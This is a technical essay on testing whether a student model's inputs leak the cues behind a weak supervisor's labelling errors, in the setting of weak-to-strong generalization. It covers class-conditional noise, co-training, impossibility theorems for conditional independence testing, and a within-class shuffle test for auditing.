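# Testing whether a student's inputs carry information about the cues behind a supervisor's errors

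## Which independence is needed, and why

In supervised learning, a model (the student) learns from labels supplied by a person or another model (the supervisor). Some of those labels are wrong. Annotators misread photographs, rules of thumb give wrong answers, and a small language model grading a larger one misjudges work it cannot follow. AI safety researchers are interested in this arrangement because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied a small-scale version of that problem at OpenAI by training models of the GPT-4 family on labels from much weaker models. The students usually outperformed their supervisors, even though the training rewarded only agreement with the supervisor, errors included. On language tasks, a GPT-4 student with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically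 recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models.

On new items, a student can reproduce its supervisor's errors only if something in its input predicts them. Suppose the supervisor overrates text with tidy formatting. A student that sees the formatting can learn when the supervisor goes wrong, but one that receives only the bare text cannot, unless the wording reveals the formatting. Testing for such a leak means testing for conditional independence.

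### From cues to labels

Here, each item is a question with a proposed answer. The truth Y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The supervisor uses a set of cues S to assign a label L, which is 1 for "correct". Some cues are informative, such as a citation that checks out, and others are only persuasive, such as headings or a confident tone. The student receives a view V, which is meant to exclude the cues, and learns to predict L. With enough data and a standard loss function, its output for a view v approaches P(L=1|V=v), the chance that the supervisor would accept an item with that view. The goal, however, is to estimate P(Y=1|V=v), the chance that the answer is correct given that view.

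Two variables, S and V, are independent given a third, C, if, once C is known, learning one gives no further information about the other. In symbols, p(s,v|c) = p(s|c)·p(v|c) for every value c that can occur. Conditioning matters because S and V both carry information about the truth, Y. Correct answers tend to look correct to both the supervisor and the student, so S and V will be dependent in any useful set-up. That dependence is desirable, but Y should account for all of it, so in the simplest case C is Y.

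Now suppose that L depends only on S and on private randomness, such as a coin flip or a slip of the finger, which is unrelated to the view and the truth. If S is independent of V given Y, then so is L:

P(L=1|V=v, Y=y) = Σₛ P(L=1|S=s) · P(S=s|V=v, Y=y)
= Σₛ P(L=1|S=s) · P(S=s|Y=y)
= P(L=1|Y=y).

The first line uses the assumption about the supervisor, and the second uses the independence of S and V. The last line does not depend on v, as claimed.

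The first assumption is restrictive only because it requires U to be independent of V. Writing the label as a fixed function of the cues and an extra random variable U gives what Dawid (2014), in *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective*, calls a functional model, and he points out that any conditional distribution has such a representation, usually many. Under the independence requirement, for example, a supervisor's fatigue counts as private randomness only as long as the student cannot see the time of day.

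The converse fails, because L can be independent of V given Y even when S is not. The simplest case is a cue that the supervisor sees and ignores. If the student's view reveals the typeface but the typeface never affects the label, this leak does not harm the student. Leaks can also cancel. Suppose formatting and length each raise the chance of acceptance by 0.2, and some feature of the view makes formatting more likely by 0.3 and length less likely by 0.3. The feature then raises the chance of acceptance by 0.06 through formatting and lowers it by 0.06 through length, so neither leak can be detected from the label until someone changes the supervisor.

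We can test whether V is independent of L or of S. For a particular student, the required condition is that L and V are independent, and L is always recorded, whereas S may be only an impression in an annotator's head. Independence of S and V is a stronger condition that covers every supervisor who relies only on those cues.

### What the student learns when the condition holds

Let a be the rate at which the supervisor says 1 on true items and b the rate at which it says 1 on false ones. If L is independent of V given Y, these rates are the same for every view, and splitting on the truth gives

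P(L=1|V) = a·P(Y=1|V) + b·P(Y=0|V) = b + (a−b)·P(Y=1|V).

Machine-learning researchers call this class-conditional noise. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2021) define it for any number of classes in *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption*. A fixed table gives the probability of each label for each true class, and the label is independent of the input given the true class. The alternative is instance-dependent noise, in which items of the same class differ in their chance of a wrong label. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) describes this kind as frequent in practice.

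As long as a exceeds b, the formula is an increasing straight line in P(Y=1|V). The student's output is therefore not the correct probability, but it still ranks items correctly by how likely they are to be true, so only the cut-off needs correcting. An output above 0.5 means that P(Y=1|V) exceeds (0.5−b)/(a−b). With a=0.9 and b=0.3 that is 0.2/0.6, or one third, so a student that accepts whatever scores above 0.5 can accept items that are probably false. Moving the cut-off to (a+b)/2, here 0.6, fixes this because that output corresponds to a true probability of one half.

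The effect can be larger than a third. With a=0.9 and b=0.6, every output is above 0.5, so the student accepts everything, although its ranking is still perfect. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), from gamma-ray astronomy, treats the threshold as the only difficulty with such noise, since a learner can get an optimal scoring function directly from the noisy labels. *Noise tolerance of learning to rank under class-conditional label noise* (2022) concludes that for ranking, which needs no threshold, the optimum on noisy labels is also an optimum on clean ones. Setting the threshold requires estimates of a and b, and the direct way to get them is from a trusted set, meaning items for which the truth is known independently of the supervisor.

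The condition can fail while the averages stay the same. Suppose one in three false answers is polished, and the supervisor accepts a false answer with probability 0.8 if it is polished and 0.05 if it is not. The average is (0.8 + 2×0.05)/3 = 0.3, the same b as before. The supervisor still accepts true answers with probability 0.9, whether or not they are polished.

A student whose view reveals the truth completely and carries no further information about polish gives false answers 0.3 and true ones 0.9, so a cut-off at 0.6 separates them without error. A student that also sees polish gives a polished false answer 0.8, which is a faithful prediction of the label but is above both the 0.5 and the 0.6 cut-offs.

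The student's ranking of answers is also wrong. For an unpolished answer, the student's output is 0.05 + 0.85·P(Y=1|V), which stays below 0.8 until the answer is about 88 per cent likely to be true. A polished answer that is certainly false therefore outranks an unpolished one with an 85 per cent chance of being right, and adjusting a single threshold cannot fix this.

Some leaks do less damage than that. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) proves the general version of the formula, in which a and b can vary from input to input. It also shows that the best classifier at the 0.5 cut-off is unchanged if the chance of a flipped label varies with the input but is the same for true and false items and always below one half. The ranking of items can still change. For example, an item that is 90 per cent likely to be true, with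 a flip rate of 0.4, gets an output of 0.58, while an item that is 60 per cent likely to be true, with no flips, gets 0.60. Both outputs are on the correct side of 0.5, but they are in the wrong order. The result for classifiers does not cover the polish example, because the supervisor flips polished false answers 80 per cent of the time and polished true ones 10 per cent.

In the polish example, the supervisor's error rates are identical for the two students, so measuring the supervisor's accuracy could not have revealed the problem. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show the same thing for numerical labels and linear students, where a student inherits the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. In one of their examples, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in each of two worlds, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in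 the other, depending on whether the student can represent the largest component of the supervisor's error. A limited student may therefore be unable to use a leak that a more capable one would exploit. Independence of L and V given Y protects students of any capacity, so it is harder to satisfy.

### Where the assumption comes from

The independence condition predates concern about weak supervisors. In *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, Blum and Mitchell (1998) wanted to classify web pages with very few hand-made labels. Each page had two views: the words on the page and the words in the hyperlinks pointing to it. They assumed that the two views are independent given the page's class. Under this assumption, they proved that a weak initial predictor on one view is enough to learn an accurate classifier on the other from unlabelled pages alone, provided the class of functions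 is learnable under random label noise.

The proof uses the same argument as this section, with the roles renamed. The weak predictor is the supervisor. It sees the first view, and its guesses are the labels for a student that sees only the second. Under the independence assumption, the errors in those labels are class-conditional noise. Blum and Mitchell write α for the error rate on positives and β for the error rate on negatives, and require α+β<1, which is the same as a>b. The running time in their lemma grows polynomially in 1/(1−α−β), or 1/(a−b), so a student can still learn from a supervisor that barely distinguishes true from false, but learning takes much longer.

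One of their illustrations is a rule that calls a page a course home page if it contains the word "handouts". In their data, 22 per cent of pages were course pages. If one page in ten contained the word, and half of those were course pages, a would be 0.05/0.22, or about 0.23, and b would be 0.05/0.78, or about 0.06. A student trained on that rule would score every page below 0.5 and still rank them correctly.

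"Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training" assumes that the words on a page and the words in links to it are independent given the page's class. It calls this "somewhat plausible", since the person who writes a page is usually not the person who links to it, but adds that its own theorem gives a reason for doubt. Under exact independence, unlabelled pages narrow the possible classifications to the right one, its negation and the two trivial ones, and a slight initial bias is enough to choose among them. The assumption is suspect because it allows so much to be learned without labels. The experiment was encouraging, with error falling from 11.1 to 5.0 per cent starting from twelve labelled pages, but it measured accuracy and did not test independence.

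Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, carry the result over to weak supervisors and strong students. Their restatement has a useful consequence for two classes. Within one class, let the supervisor err at rate α and the student at rate e. Because the two are independent given the class, they disagree at rate α(1−e) + (1−α)e, which rearranges to

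e = (disagreement − α)/(1−2α).

With more than two classes the right-hand side is an upper bound, and α must be below one half however many classes there are. Among the false answers of the running example α is 0.3, so a student that disagrees with the supervisor on 34 per cent of them is wrong on 10 per cent. A perfect student disagrees on exactly 30 per cent, which is the least the condition allows. Closer agreement is evidence of a leak, and Chen and colleagues found such agreement in a collection of a million clothing photographs.

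Lang and colleagues also object to class-conditional noise as a general model of weak supervision. They observe that a rule or a small model is a deterministic function of its input, so no outside process corrupts the labels, and some inputs get the wrong label every time. This objection holds when the student sees the same input as the supervisor, but not when the supervisor's evidence is hidden from the student. Many values of that evidence, S, can then lie behind one value of the student's input, V, so a fixed rule applied to S looks random to the student. Withholding the cues can therefore create all the randomness in the noise formula.

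### The vocabulary of tests

A statistical test takes a sample of n items and either rejects a null hypothesis or does not. The null hypothesis here is that S and V (or L and V) are independent given C, which covers a very large and varied set of distributions. A false alarm, or type I error, is a rejection when the null hypothesis is true. The level of a test is the highest false-alarm rate allowed, often 5 per cent. The test respects its level at sample size n if its false-alarm rate is no higher than the level for every distribution in the set. Power is the probability that the test rejects when a particular dependence is present. A test that ignores the data and rejects at random one time in twenty has a level of 5 per cent and a power of 5 per cent against every dependence, so a test is useful only against dependences for which its power exceeds its level.

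Many tests respect their level only approximately, as n grows, and there the order of the promises matters. Shah and Peters (2019), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, distinguish the two versions:

- Uniform level: the worst false-alarm rate over all independent distributions together settles at or below 5 per cent as n grows, so one sample size is large enough for all of them.
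- Pointwise level: for each independent distribution separately, the rate eventually settles at or below 5 per cent, but the sample size it takes may differ for each and have no upper limit.

A test can have pointwise level without having uniform level. Suppose the independent distributions are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and a test raises false alarms half the time on distribution k until it has k samples, then keeps to its intended false alarm rate. The test has pointwise level because its false alarm rate is eventually correct on every distribution. But with a million samples it still fails on distribution two million, so a user who does not know which distribution produced the data has no protection against false alarms. Shah and Peters therefore treat uniform level as the minimum requirement in practice.

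These guarantees about level all concern false alarms. When the null hypothesis is "no leak", a low level limits how often the designer of the view is wrongly accused of a leak, but it does not limit how often a real leak goes unnoticed. Certifying that there is no leak is therefore a separate task from detecting one, and it requires far more than a test that failed to reject the null hypothesis.

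### What has to be held fixed

How hard the testing problem is depends mostly on C.

Independence is easiest to test when the truth Y is a class, such as correct or incorrect, and is known for a trusted set of items. The test splits these items by Y and randomly shuffles the supervisor's labels L within each group. If L and the view V are independent given Y, the shuffled data are as probable as the real data. Any measure of association, such as the accuracy of a probe (a model trained to predict the supervisor's error from the view), should then be similar on both. The test rejects independence if the measure is higher on the real data than on 95 per cent of the shuffles. If the items are drawn independently, the false-alarm rate is at most 5 per cent at every sample size, however complicated the view. Shah and Peters exclude this discrete case from their negative result because it reduces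 to ordinary independence testing within each group. The test's power still depends on choosing a probe that can detect the association.

When the truth Y is a continuous score, such as the quality of an essay, hardly any two items share a value of Y, so there is almost nothing to shuffle. Grouping items with similar scores does not restore the guarantee, because scores still vary within a group. S and V both follow that variation, so they are dependent even without a leak. Shah and Peters prove that, in this setting, no test of valid level has power against any alternative unless further assumptions narrow the null hypothesis.

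Independence also guarantees less when true quality is continuous. Suppose the supervisor gives items of true quality y an average mark of m(y). Under independence, the student predicts the average of m(Y) given V. If m is a straight line, these predictions still rank items by expected quality. But if m(y) is y², an item whose quality is certain to be 0.6 scores 0.36, while an item equally likely to have quality 0 or 1 scores 0.5 and ranks higher, even though its expected quality is only 0.5.

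The same difficulty arises with a class label when the student is already allowed to see some content and the question is whether the rest of its view adds information about the cues. C is then the truth together with the allowed content, and text or image content is effectively continuous, in that no two items match. If the condition still holds, the noise formula keeps its form, but a and b become functions of the allowed content, and the student can learn how they vary. For example, if a supervisor regularly accepts proofs with a certain plausible but invalid step, a student that must read the proofs can learn to accept that step too, whatever formatting or tone its designer withholds. Testing given the allowed content excludes such errors by construction. Testing given Y alone would correctly count them as a leak, but the designer could not remove that leak without removing the task.

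In the remaining situation nobody knows Y. Burns and colleagues had correct labels for their experiments, but they note that tasks beyond human evaluation will have none. Without Y, the joint behaviour of L and V can never refute the condition, because the data are always compatible with the supervisor never being wrong. In that case L equals Y and is independent of everything given Y. Records of S help a little. If Y has two values and S and V are independent given Y, a table of S against V must be a mixture of two tables that each show independence. Some tables fail this test, but a table that passes may be a mixture over some other hidden variable unrelated to the truth.

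Li and Cai make the corresponding point for numerical labels. Adding any function to the truth and subtracting it from every supervisor's error leaves every label unchanged. They construct two worlds with identical unlabelled data. Training on a given supervisor's labels makes the student better than that supervisor in one world and worse in the other, so any rule for telling which will happen is wrong at least half the time in one of the worlds, however much unlabelled data it has. Some correct labels are therefore necessary, but there need not be many. In their analysis, the number needed to choose among m supervisors depends on at most m−1 unresolved directions, however many dimensions the student's representation has.

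## Proofs that no assumption-free test exists

Even with correct labels for every item, nobody can test whether the cue S and the view V are independent given a continuous C without assuming something about their joint distribution. Shah and Peters proved this for tests that keep the false-alarm rate at or below a chosen level for every distribution in which S and V are independent given C. Later proofs show that weakening this requirement helps only a little.

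### The theorem

Let S, V and C be numbers, or lists of numbers, with a joint probability density. No exact value of C then has positive probability. A test receives n items drawn independently from one distribution and may use random numbers of its own. For any such test and any level α, Shah and Peters prove the following:

Suppose a test's false-alarm rate at sample size n is at most α for every distribution in which S and V are independent given C. Then the test also rejects with probability at most α for every distribution in which S and V are dependent given C.

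The theorem holds at each sample size separately, so collecting more items does not help. It also holds when all the variables must lie within a fixed range, although that restriction makes averages well behaved. It applies even to obvious leaks. In one of Shah and Peters's examples, S follows a standard normal distribution, V is S plus a little noise, and C is unrelated to both. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, the correlation between the view and the cue is above 0.9999. A test with a guaranteed 5 per cent level still detects this leak at most 5 per cent of the time, which is no better than rejecting at random at that rate.

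The contrapositive is more useful in practice. When C is continuous, a test's power against any one dependence cannot exceed its worst false-alarm rate. If a test detects some leak 80 per cent of the time, there are leak-free distributions on which its false-alarm rate is arbitrarily close to 80 per cent, or higher. The test's user therefore has to judge whether their data could come from such a distribution.

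The theorem still holds if uniform level is required only in the long run. *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* (Sutherland, 2026) gives a short reason. If a test's worst false-alarm rate from some sample size onwards is 6 per cent, cancelling one rejection in six at random lowers it to 5 per cent. The corrected test has an exact level, so the theorem applies to it, and as the worst rate approaches 5 per cent, the share of rejections cancelled shrinks to zero.

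For ordinary independence, by contrast, there is no C, and shuffling the values of S among all the items gives a correct false-alarm rate at every sample size and for every distribution, just as shuffling within classes does when C is a class. Sutherland proves that a test of this kind can also have power that tends to 1 against every dependence as the sample grows. Some dependences still need far larger samples to detect than others.

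Shuffling among all items fails once C matters, because it also breaks the legitimate link between S and C. After a shuffle, a weak essay may carry the cue of a strong one, so the real data differ from the shuffled data even when there is no leak. Shuffling only among items with the same C would avoid this, but when C is continuous, no two items share a value, so there is nothing to shuffle.

### A digit nobody looks at

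*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the theorem with a hidden digit. C is normally distributed, and the hidden digit is its thirtieth decimal place. S is this digit plus normal noise, and V is the same digit plus separate noise.

S and V are independent given C, because C fixes the digit and the two noise terms are separate. An analyst would still report a strong leak. The digit has a variance of 8.25 and each noise term a variance of 1, so S and V have a correlation of 8.25/9.25, or about 0.89. Grouping the items by the first ten decimals of C leaves that correlation unchanged, and a plot of S or V against C shows no pattern.

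Now suppose that the digit comes from a ten-sided die rolled independently of C. Every plot looks the same as before, but this time the leak is real. Only the thirtieth decimal of C distinguishes the two cases, and ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about sixteen significant digits. Adding a check of the thirtieth decimal would not solve the problem, because the digit could instead be in the thirty-first place or the thousandth.

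### The proof

The general proof uses the same method on an arbitrary dependent distribution Q. Suppose a test with level α rejects Q with probability greater than α. Shah and Peters construct a distribution P under which S and V are independent given C, but the test still rejects with probability greater than α. That contradicts the test's level, so no such Q can exist.

The original construction uses binary digits, but decimal digits illustrate it just as well. For example, an item might have S = 0.7316, V = 0.4172 and C = 0.5894.

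1. Cut each number off after two digits, which leaves S = 0.73, V = 0.41 and C = 0.58.
2. Write the digits of S at the end of C, so that C becomes 0.5873. Anyone who knows C can now read off the shortened S.
3. Fill the next places of all three with fresh random digits, for example S = 0.7308, V = 0.4195 and C = 0.587362. This noise restores a probability density, which the theorem requires of P as well as Q.

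The new C determines the first two digits of S, and the remaining digits are fresh noise. S and V are therefore independent given C. The dependence between S and V has become a dependence of V on the far digits of C.

Every number has moved by less than 0.01. Keeping more digits in the first step makes the movement arbitrarily small, so a whole sample of n items from P can be arbitrarily close to a sample from Q.

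For most tests used in practice, this nearly completes the proof. Suppose the test rejects when the sample falls in one of finitely many boxes, where a box is a range of values for each measurement. A sample well inside a box stays there when every number changes slightly. With enough digits, the test therefore rejects P almost as often as it rejects Q, and the difference can be made smaller than the gap between β and α.

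However, the theorem covers all tests, including those that check for hidden digits. For example, a test could be designed not to reject whenever the third and fourth digits of C match the first two digits of S. It would then never falsely reject under the construction above.

Shah and Peters therefore construct K! ways to encode S in the far digits of C, one for each ordering of K objects, where K exceeds both the sample size and the number of grid steps in a unit interval. The resulting distributions overlap very little. Any rejection region matches a finite collection of boxes except on a set of tiny volume, and a counting argument shows that at least one encoding puts little probability on that set. The full proof bounds several small losses of this kind, and the bounds add up to β − α. Because some of the inequalities are strict, the total loss is less than β − α and the rejection rate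 on P stays above α.

P therefore depends on the test, the sample size and Q. No single independent distribution defeats every test. A second test that inspects the right digits may handle P correctly, but some other independent distribution defeats it.

### Far apart and still indistinguishable

Some impossibility results hold because the two hypotheses are too close together. Closeness is usually measured by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Using a sample of n items increases that distance by at most a factor of n. If independent distributions came arbitrarily close to Q, no test could separate them from Q at any fixed sample size.

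Conditional independence is untestable for a different reason, which Shah and Peters show with a distribution where S and V are dependent given C. C is uniform between −1 and 1. A fair coin, independent of C, decides whether S and V are both positive or both negative, and their sizes are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Shah and Peters prove that this distribution is at a distance of at least 1/24 from every conditionally independent distribution on the same range.

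Suppose S and V are independent given C under P, and f(C) and g(C) are their averages given C. Then the product (S − f(C))·(V − g(C)) averages zero under P. Under Q, S and V average zero and are unrelated to C, so the average of the product is 1/4, the average of S·V, plus the average of f(C)·g(C).

Under P, conditional independence makes the average of f(C)·g(C) equal to the average of S·V. If P and Q are a distance δ apart, each average differs by at most 2δ between P and Q, so the product averages at least 1/2 − 4δ under Q. But the product lies between −4 and 4, so its average can differ by at most 8δ between the two distributions. Hence 1/2 − 4δ ≤ 8δ, and δ is at least 1/24.

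Sutherland uses a family of independent distributions that are much further from Q than that. In each one, the range of C is divided into thin stripes of equal width, and S and V are both positive in the odd stripes and both negative in the even ones. C determines the sign, so S and V are independent given C. The sign always matches the stripe in this distribution but matches it only half the time under Q, so the distance between the two distributions is 1/2. Someone who knew the width of the stripes could tell the two apart with ten items, because the chance that all ten signs match under Q is only 1 in 1,024.

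Nobody knows the stripes. To see why this is fatal, suppose we cut the range of C into K stripes and choose the sign in each by a separate coin flip, made once before any data arrive. Every possible set of flips gives a conditionally independent distribution, so a test with level α rejects with probability at most α for each set, and therefore also on average over all the sets.

If n items drawn from this average fall in n different stripes, their signs come from n separate fair coins, exactly as under Q. The data can differ from Q only when two items share a stripe, which happens with probability at most n(n−1)/(2K) when there are K stripes. For 1,000 items and a billion stripes, that is about 0.0005, so the test's power against Q is at most α + 0.0005. The added term goes to zero as K grows, so the power is at most α, which proves the theorem for this Q without using digits.

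The convex hull of a collection of distributions is the set of all their averages. Shah and Peters draw on older work showing that a hypothesis can be untestable only if the convex hull of the null comes arbitrarily close to the alternatives. Conditional independence is unusual because its null hypothesis stays a fixed distance from some alternatives, but the null's convex hull comes arbitrarily close to them. So although any one leak-free explanation of the data might be easy to check, there are too many to check together.

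### An explanation that data cannot rule out

Suppose a supervisor marks handwritten essays and is swayed by neat handwriting. The student receives only a typed copy. An audit finds that the wording predicts neatness even among essays of nearly equal quality, which suggests that the typed copy still carries information about neatness.

The designer of the view can always claim that neatness and wording both depend on some detail of quality that the audit did not measure finely enough. By the theorem, no test can reliably reject that claim while keeping its false-alarm rate at α for every leak-free distribution.

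Nobody would accept the answer if the detail were the thirtieth decimal of quality, because handwriting and vocabulary do not vary with differences that small. But that reason comes from knowledge about essays and the people who write them, not from the data.

A milder version is harder to dismiss. With 500 essays spread evenly over a 100-point scale, neighbouring essays are about a fifth of a point apart, so the data contain almost no direct evidence about finer patterns. Careful writers might well be slightly better and also slightly neater and more precise in their wording. How serious this problem is depends on how fast S and V can change as C changes, and most positive results assume a limit on that rate.

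### If the level has to hold only eventually

Many tests used in practice have only pointwise level, meaning that no single sample size makes the level hold for all independent distributions. Sutherland points out that one of the most familiar tests in statistics has the same weakness.

The t-test checks whether a distribution's mean is zero. For distributions with finite variance, it has pointwise level, and its power tends to 1 against any nonzero mean. But Bahadur and Savage proved in 1956 that no test of this hypothesis with uniform level has useful power over the same distributions. Conditional independence might similarly have had a test with pointwise level and useful power, even if no test with uniform level had useful power.

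Two published results appeared to show that a test could have pointwise level together with power tending to 1 everywhere. Györfi and Walk claimed in 2012 to have a test that makes only finitely many errors on any distribution as the sample grows. Neykov and colleagues later found a mistake in the proof, but whether some other test could do this remained open. Zhang and colleagues, who introduced a widely used test based on similarity functions called kernels, published a proposition in 2011 that would also have given pointwise level and power tending to 1 everywhere. According to Sutherland, their proof sketch applies a property of the true conditional averages to estimates of them, and one of the authors has acknowledged the gap.

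In September 2026 Sutherland proved that no repair is possible. For any test with pointwise level α and any positive margin ε, there is a dependent distribution on which the test's power ends up no higher than α + ε, however many items it receives. Therefore no test with pointwise level below 1 is consistent, where "consistent" means that the test's power tends to 1 against every dependence. Both earlier conclusions are false without further assumptions.

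Her proof uses the stripes repeatedly to build a distribution on which a given test fails. She supposes that the test is consistent and divides the range of C into slabs. In the first slab, which has most of the probability, S and V are independent. In the second, she places a small amount of the distribution in which a coin flip gives S and V the same sign.

Because the mixture is dependent, the test must reject it with high probability at some sample size n₁. We then make that slab conditionally independent by replacing its coin flips with stripes so thin that the rejection probability at n₁ hardly changes. We give all later slabs so little probability that a sample of n₁ items almost certainly contains nothing from them. Then we repeat the procedure in the third slab with a larger sample size n₂, and continue indefinitely.

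The finished distribution has independence in the first slab and stripes in all the others. C determines both the slab and the stripe, so S and V are independent given C. But the test rejects with high probability at n₁, n₂ and every later sample size in the sequence, so its false-alarm rate does not converge to α. The same construction works against any test whose power rises above α + ε for every dependence.

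This can happen even when each distribution is smooth. Sutherland gives a version in which gentle waves replace the stripes. The independent distributions then have continuous densities, and the behaviour of S and V changes continuously with C. The dependent distributions are smoother still. But no single limit on how fast the behaviour may change holds for all the distributions, because the frequency of the waves depends on the test.

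When choosing the student's view, a designer may want to drop some input features without losing information about the truth. This requires the dropped features to be independent of the truth given the remaining ones, which is also a conditional independence. If the features and the truth are continuous, Sutherland's theorem again implies that no consistent test with pointwise level below 1 exists.

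Pointwise level does buy something, however. Sutherland constructs a test with pointwise level α whose power ends up strictly above α against every dependence, which the first theorem forbids for uniform level. The test uses a number D between 0 and 1 that measures conditional dependence and is zero only under conditional independence. It estimates D by cutting the range of C into cells that become narrower as the sample grows, and then rejects with probability

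α + (1−α)·min(1, D/δ),

where δ is a threshold that the user chooses. With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, a leak with D = 0.02 leads to rejection 24 per cent of the time in large samples, and any leak with D of at least 0.1 leads to rejection almost always. A leak with D = 0.0001 gives 5.1 per cent, which is hardly an improvement on ignoring the data.

The drawback is that nobody can tell when the sample is large enough. If the independent distribution has stripes narrower than the cells, the items in each cell look dependent, and the test raises false alarms until the cells become narrower than the stripes. Lowering δ towards zero as the sample grows gives power that tends to 1 against every leak, but by Sutherland's theorem there is then some independent distribution for which the false-alarm rate keeps returning arbitrarily close to 100 per cent.

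### Measurements of finite precision

The hidden digit suggests that the problem might come from treating measurements as infinitely precise. *Topological Criteria for Hypothesis Testing with Finite-Precision Measurements* (Boeken, Skapinakis and colleagues, 2026) studies tests that could run on real instruments. An instrument reports each value to within some margin, and the user may ask for a smaller margin. The test gives a verdict once every value within the margin would lead to the same verdict, and it may also suspend judgement. This requirement excludes tests such as one that rejects whenever a reading is a rational number.

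When C is continuous, no consistent test of this kind exists for conditional independence, even if the guarantees need only hold pointwise and the user can request any level of precision. The result also covers data other than lists of numbers, including cases where S, V or C is a whole curve or a recording over time.

The main step is to show that every distribution in which S and V are dependent given C lies within measurement error of one in which they are independent. Finitely many points, each with some probability, can approximate any distribution to within the error of finite-precision measurements. If any of the points share a value of C, moving them very slightly gives each point its own value. Each value of C then determines both S and V, which makes them trivially independent given C. Every independent distribution also lies within measurement error of a dependent one.

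This alone does not rule out a test. Boeken and colleagues describe a consistent test for whether a coin's bias is a rational number or a rational number plus √2, even though every interval of biases, however small, contains members of both sets. The test works because both sets are countable, so it can check the candidates one at a time. For conditional independence, the Baire category theorem from topology shows that no comparable list of cases, each closed under approximation, can cover both hypotheses.

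Their theorem allows distributions without a density, and they left open the case where every distribution must have one. Sutherland's theorem covers that case and applies to tests with unlimited precision. She also remarks that finite precision, though natural in practice, may be a less natural restriction for this problem, because the information that would establish independence can always lie in digits beyond the instrument's precision.

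Boeken and colleagues also show that a consistent test exists if the distribution of S given C changes no faster than some known rate as C changes. The test controls false alarms uniformly over all the independent distributions that satisfy this limit. The limit has to hold for only one of S and V, so a supervisor's impression may jump when quality crosses a threshold, as long as the student's view changes gradually.

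They call the resulting test assumption-free in the sense that data can also refute the limit. The null hypothesis is that S and V are independent given C *and* that S obeys the limit, so a rejection means either that there is a leak or that S changes faster with C than the limit allows. The test's guarantee doesn't depend on assuming the limit, but someone looking for leaks still has to assume it to conclude from a rejection that there is one.

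Certifying independence is harder still, for a simpler reason. Boeken and colleagues rely on an earlier proof that every independent distribution has dependent distributions arbitrarily close to it in total variation, which can be constructed by mixing in a tiny amount of dependence. So if a procedure wrongly certifies a leaky view at most 5 per cent of the time, however slight the leak, then at any fixed sample size it also certifies a leak-free view at most 5 per cent of the time. This argument does not depend on hidden digits, so it holds even when C is discrete. A useful procedure can therefore certify only that the leak is below some positive amount.

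### Where the theorem does not apply

The theorem requires C to be continuous. Sutherland proves that comparing items with the same value of C works even when C has infinitely many possible values, as long as those values can be listed. Her test assigns half of α to the first value that appears in the data, a quarter to the second, and so on, so the total false-alarm rate cannot exceed α. Its power tends to 1 against every dependence, because any value with positive probability eventually recurs as often as needed.

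This is useful only when values recur within the sample. If C has a million equally likely values and there are 1,000 items, the expected number of matching pairs is about one half, so there is almost nothing to compare. Every number in a computer is discrete in this sense. Rounding C more coarsely creates matches but, like grouping essays with similar scores, loses the guarantee on false alarms.

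The other exemption is when the distribution of S given C is known exactly. A test can then draw fresh values of S for each item and compare them with the real ones, with a correct level at every sample size. He et al. show that a kernel test has an exact level, and power that tends to 1 against every dependence, if it is given the true conditional averages of suitable functions of S and V. The impossibility therefore comes entirely from having to estimate those averages from data. Knowing the distribution given C of either S or V is enough, which matters to a designer who controls how the cue or the view is generated.

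The theorem imposes no limit when the truth Y is either correct or incorrect and is known for every item in a trusted set. Shuffling within each class then remains exact. Fine detail in the view can make the chosen probe miss a real leak, but it cannot raise the false alarm rate above the stated level.

That protection depends on C, not on S or V. Shah and Peters note that their theorem still holds when S and V are discrete, provided that C is continuous. For example, suppose the supervisor's label is "accept" or "reject", the view shows only whether an answer has headings, and quality is a continuous score. Without an assumption about how acceptance rates vary with quality, no valid test has any power to detect whether the supervisor accepts answers with headings more often than equally good answers without them.

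The exact test also becomes unavailable if the designer replaces a binary truth with an estimated probability of being correct, because C then becomes continuous, or so finely divided that its values do not repeat.

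## Assumptions that make testing possible, and the samples they cost

When no two items share a value of C, a test has to compare items with close values, and its false-alarm rate depends on how much S and V change between those items. When values repeat, the test needs no assumption about how much S and V change, but it can still require a great many items.

### Shuffling within classes

With a binary truth, an auditor can use the within-class shuffle introduced earlier. Suppose a trusted set holds 200 correct answers and 200 incorrect ones, each with the supervisor's label. Within each class, the auditor compares the views of items that the supervisor got right with the views of items it got wrong, in five steps:

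1. Separate the correct answers from the incorrect ones, and mark each item "right" or "wrong" according to the supervisor's verdict on it.
2. Choose a statistic that tends to be large when, within a class, the views of the "right" items differ from the views of the "wrong" ones. One option is the accuracy of a probe on items held out from its training.
3. Compute the statistic on the real data.
4. Shuffle the marks among the correct answers and, separately, among the incorrect ones. Leave the views in place and compute the statistic again, including any training of the probe.
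5. Repeat step 4 many times. The p-value is the number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real data, plus one, divided by the number of shuffles plus one. Reject independence if it is at most 0.05.

Kim, Neykov and colleagues (2023), in *Conditional Independence Testing for Discrete Distributions*, used 199 shuffles in their simulations, which makes 200 arrangements with the real data. If there is no leak, the real arrangement is as likely as any other to rank in the top ten, so a test that reports a leak when it ranks there has a false-alarm rate of at most 10/200, or 5 per cent. The guarantee fails if someone trains the probe once on the real marks and then scores it on shuffled versions of the same items, because the probe has memorised some of the real arrangement.

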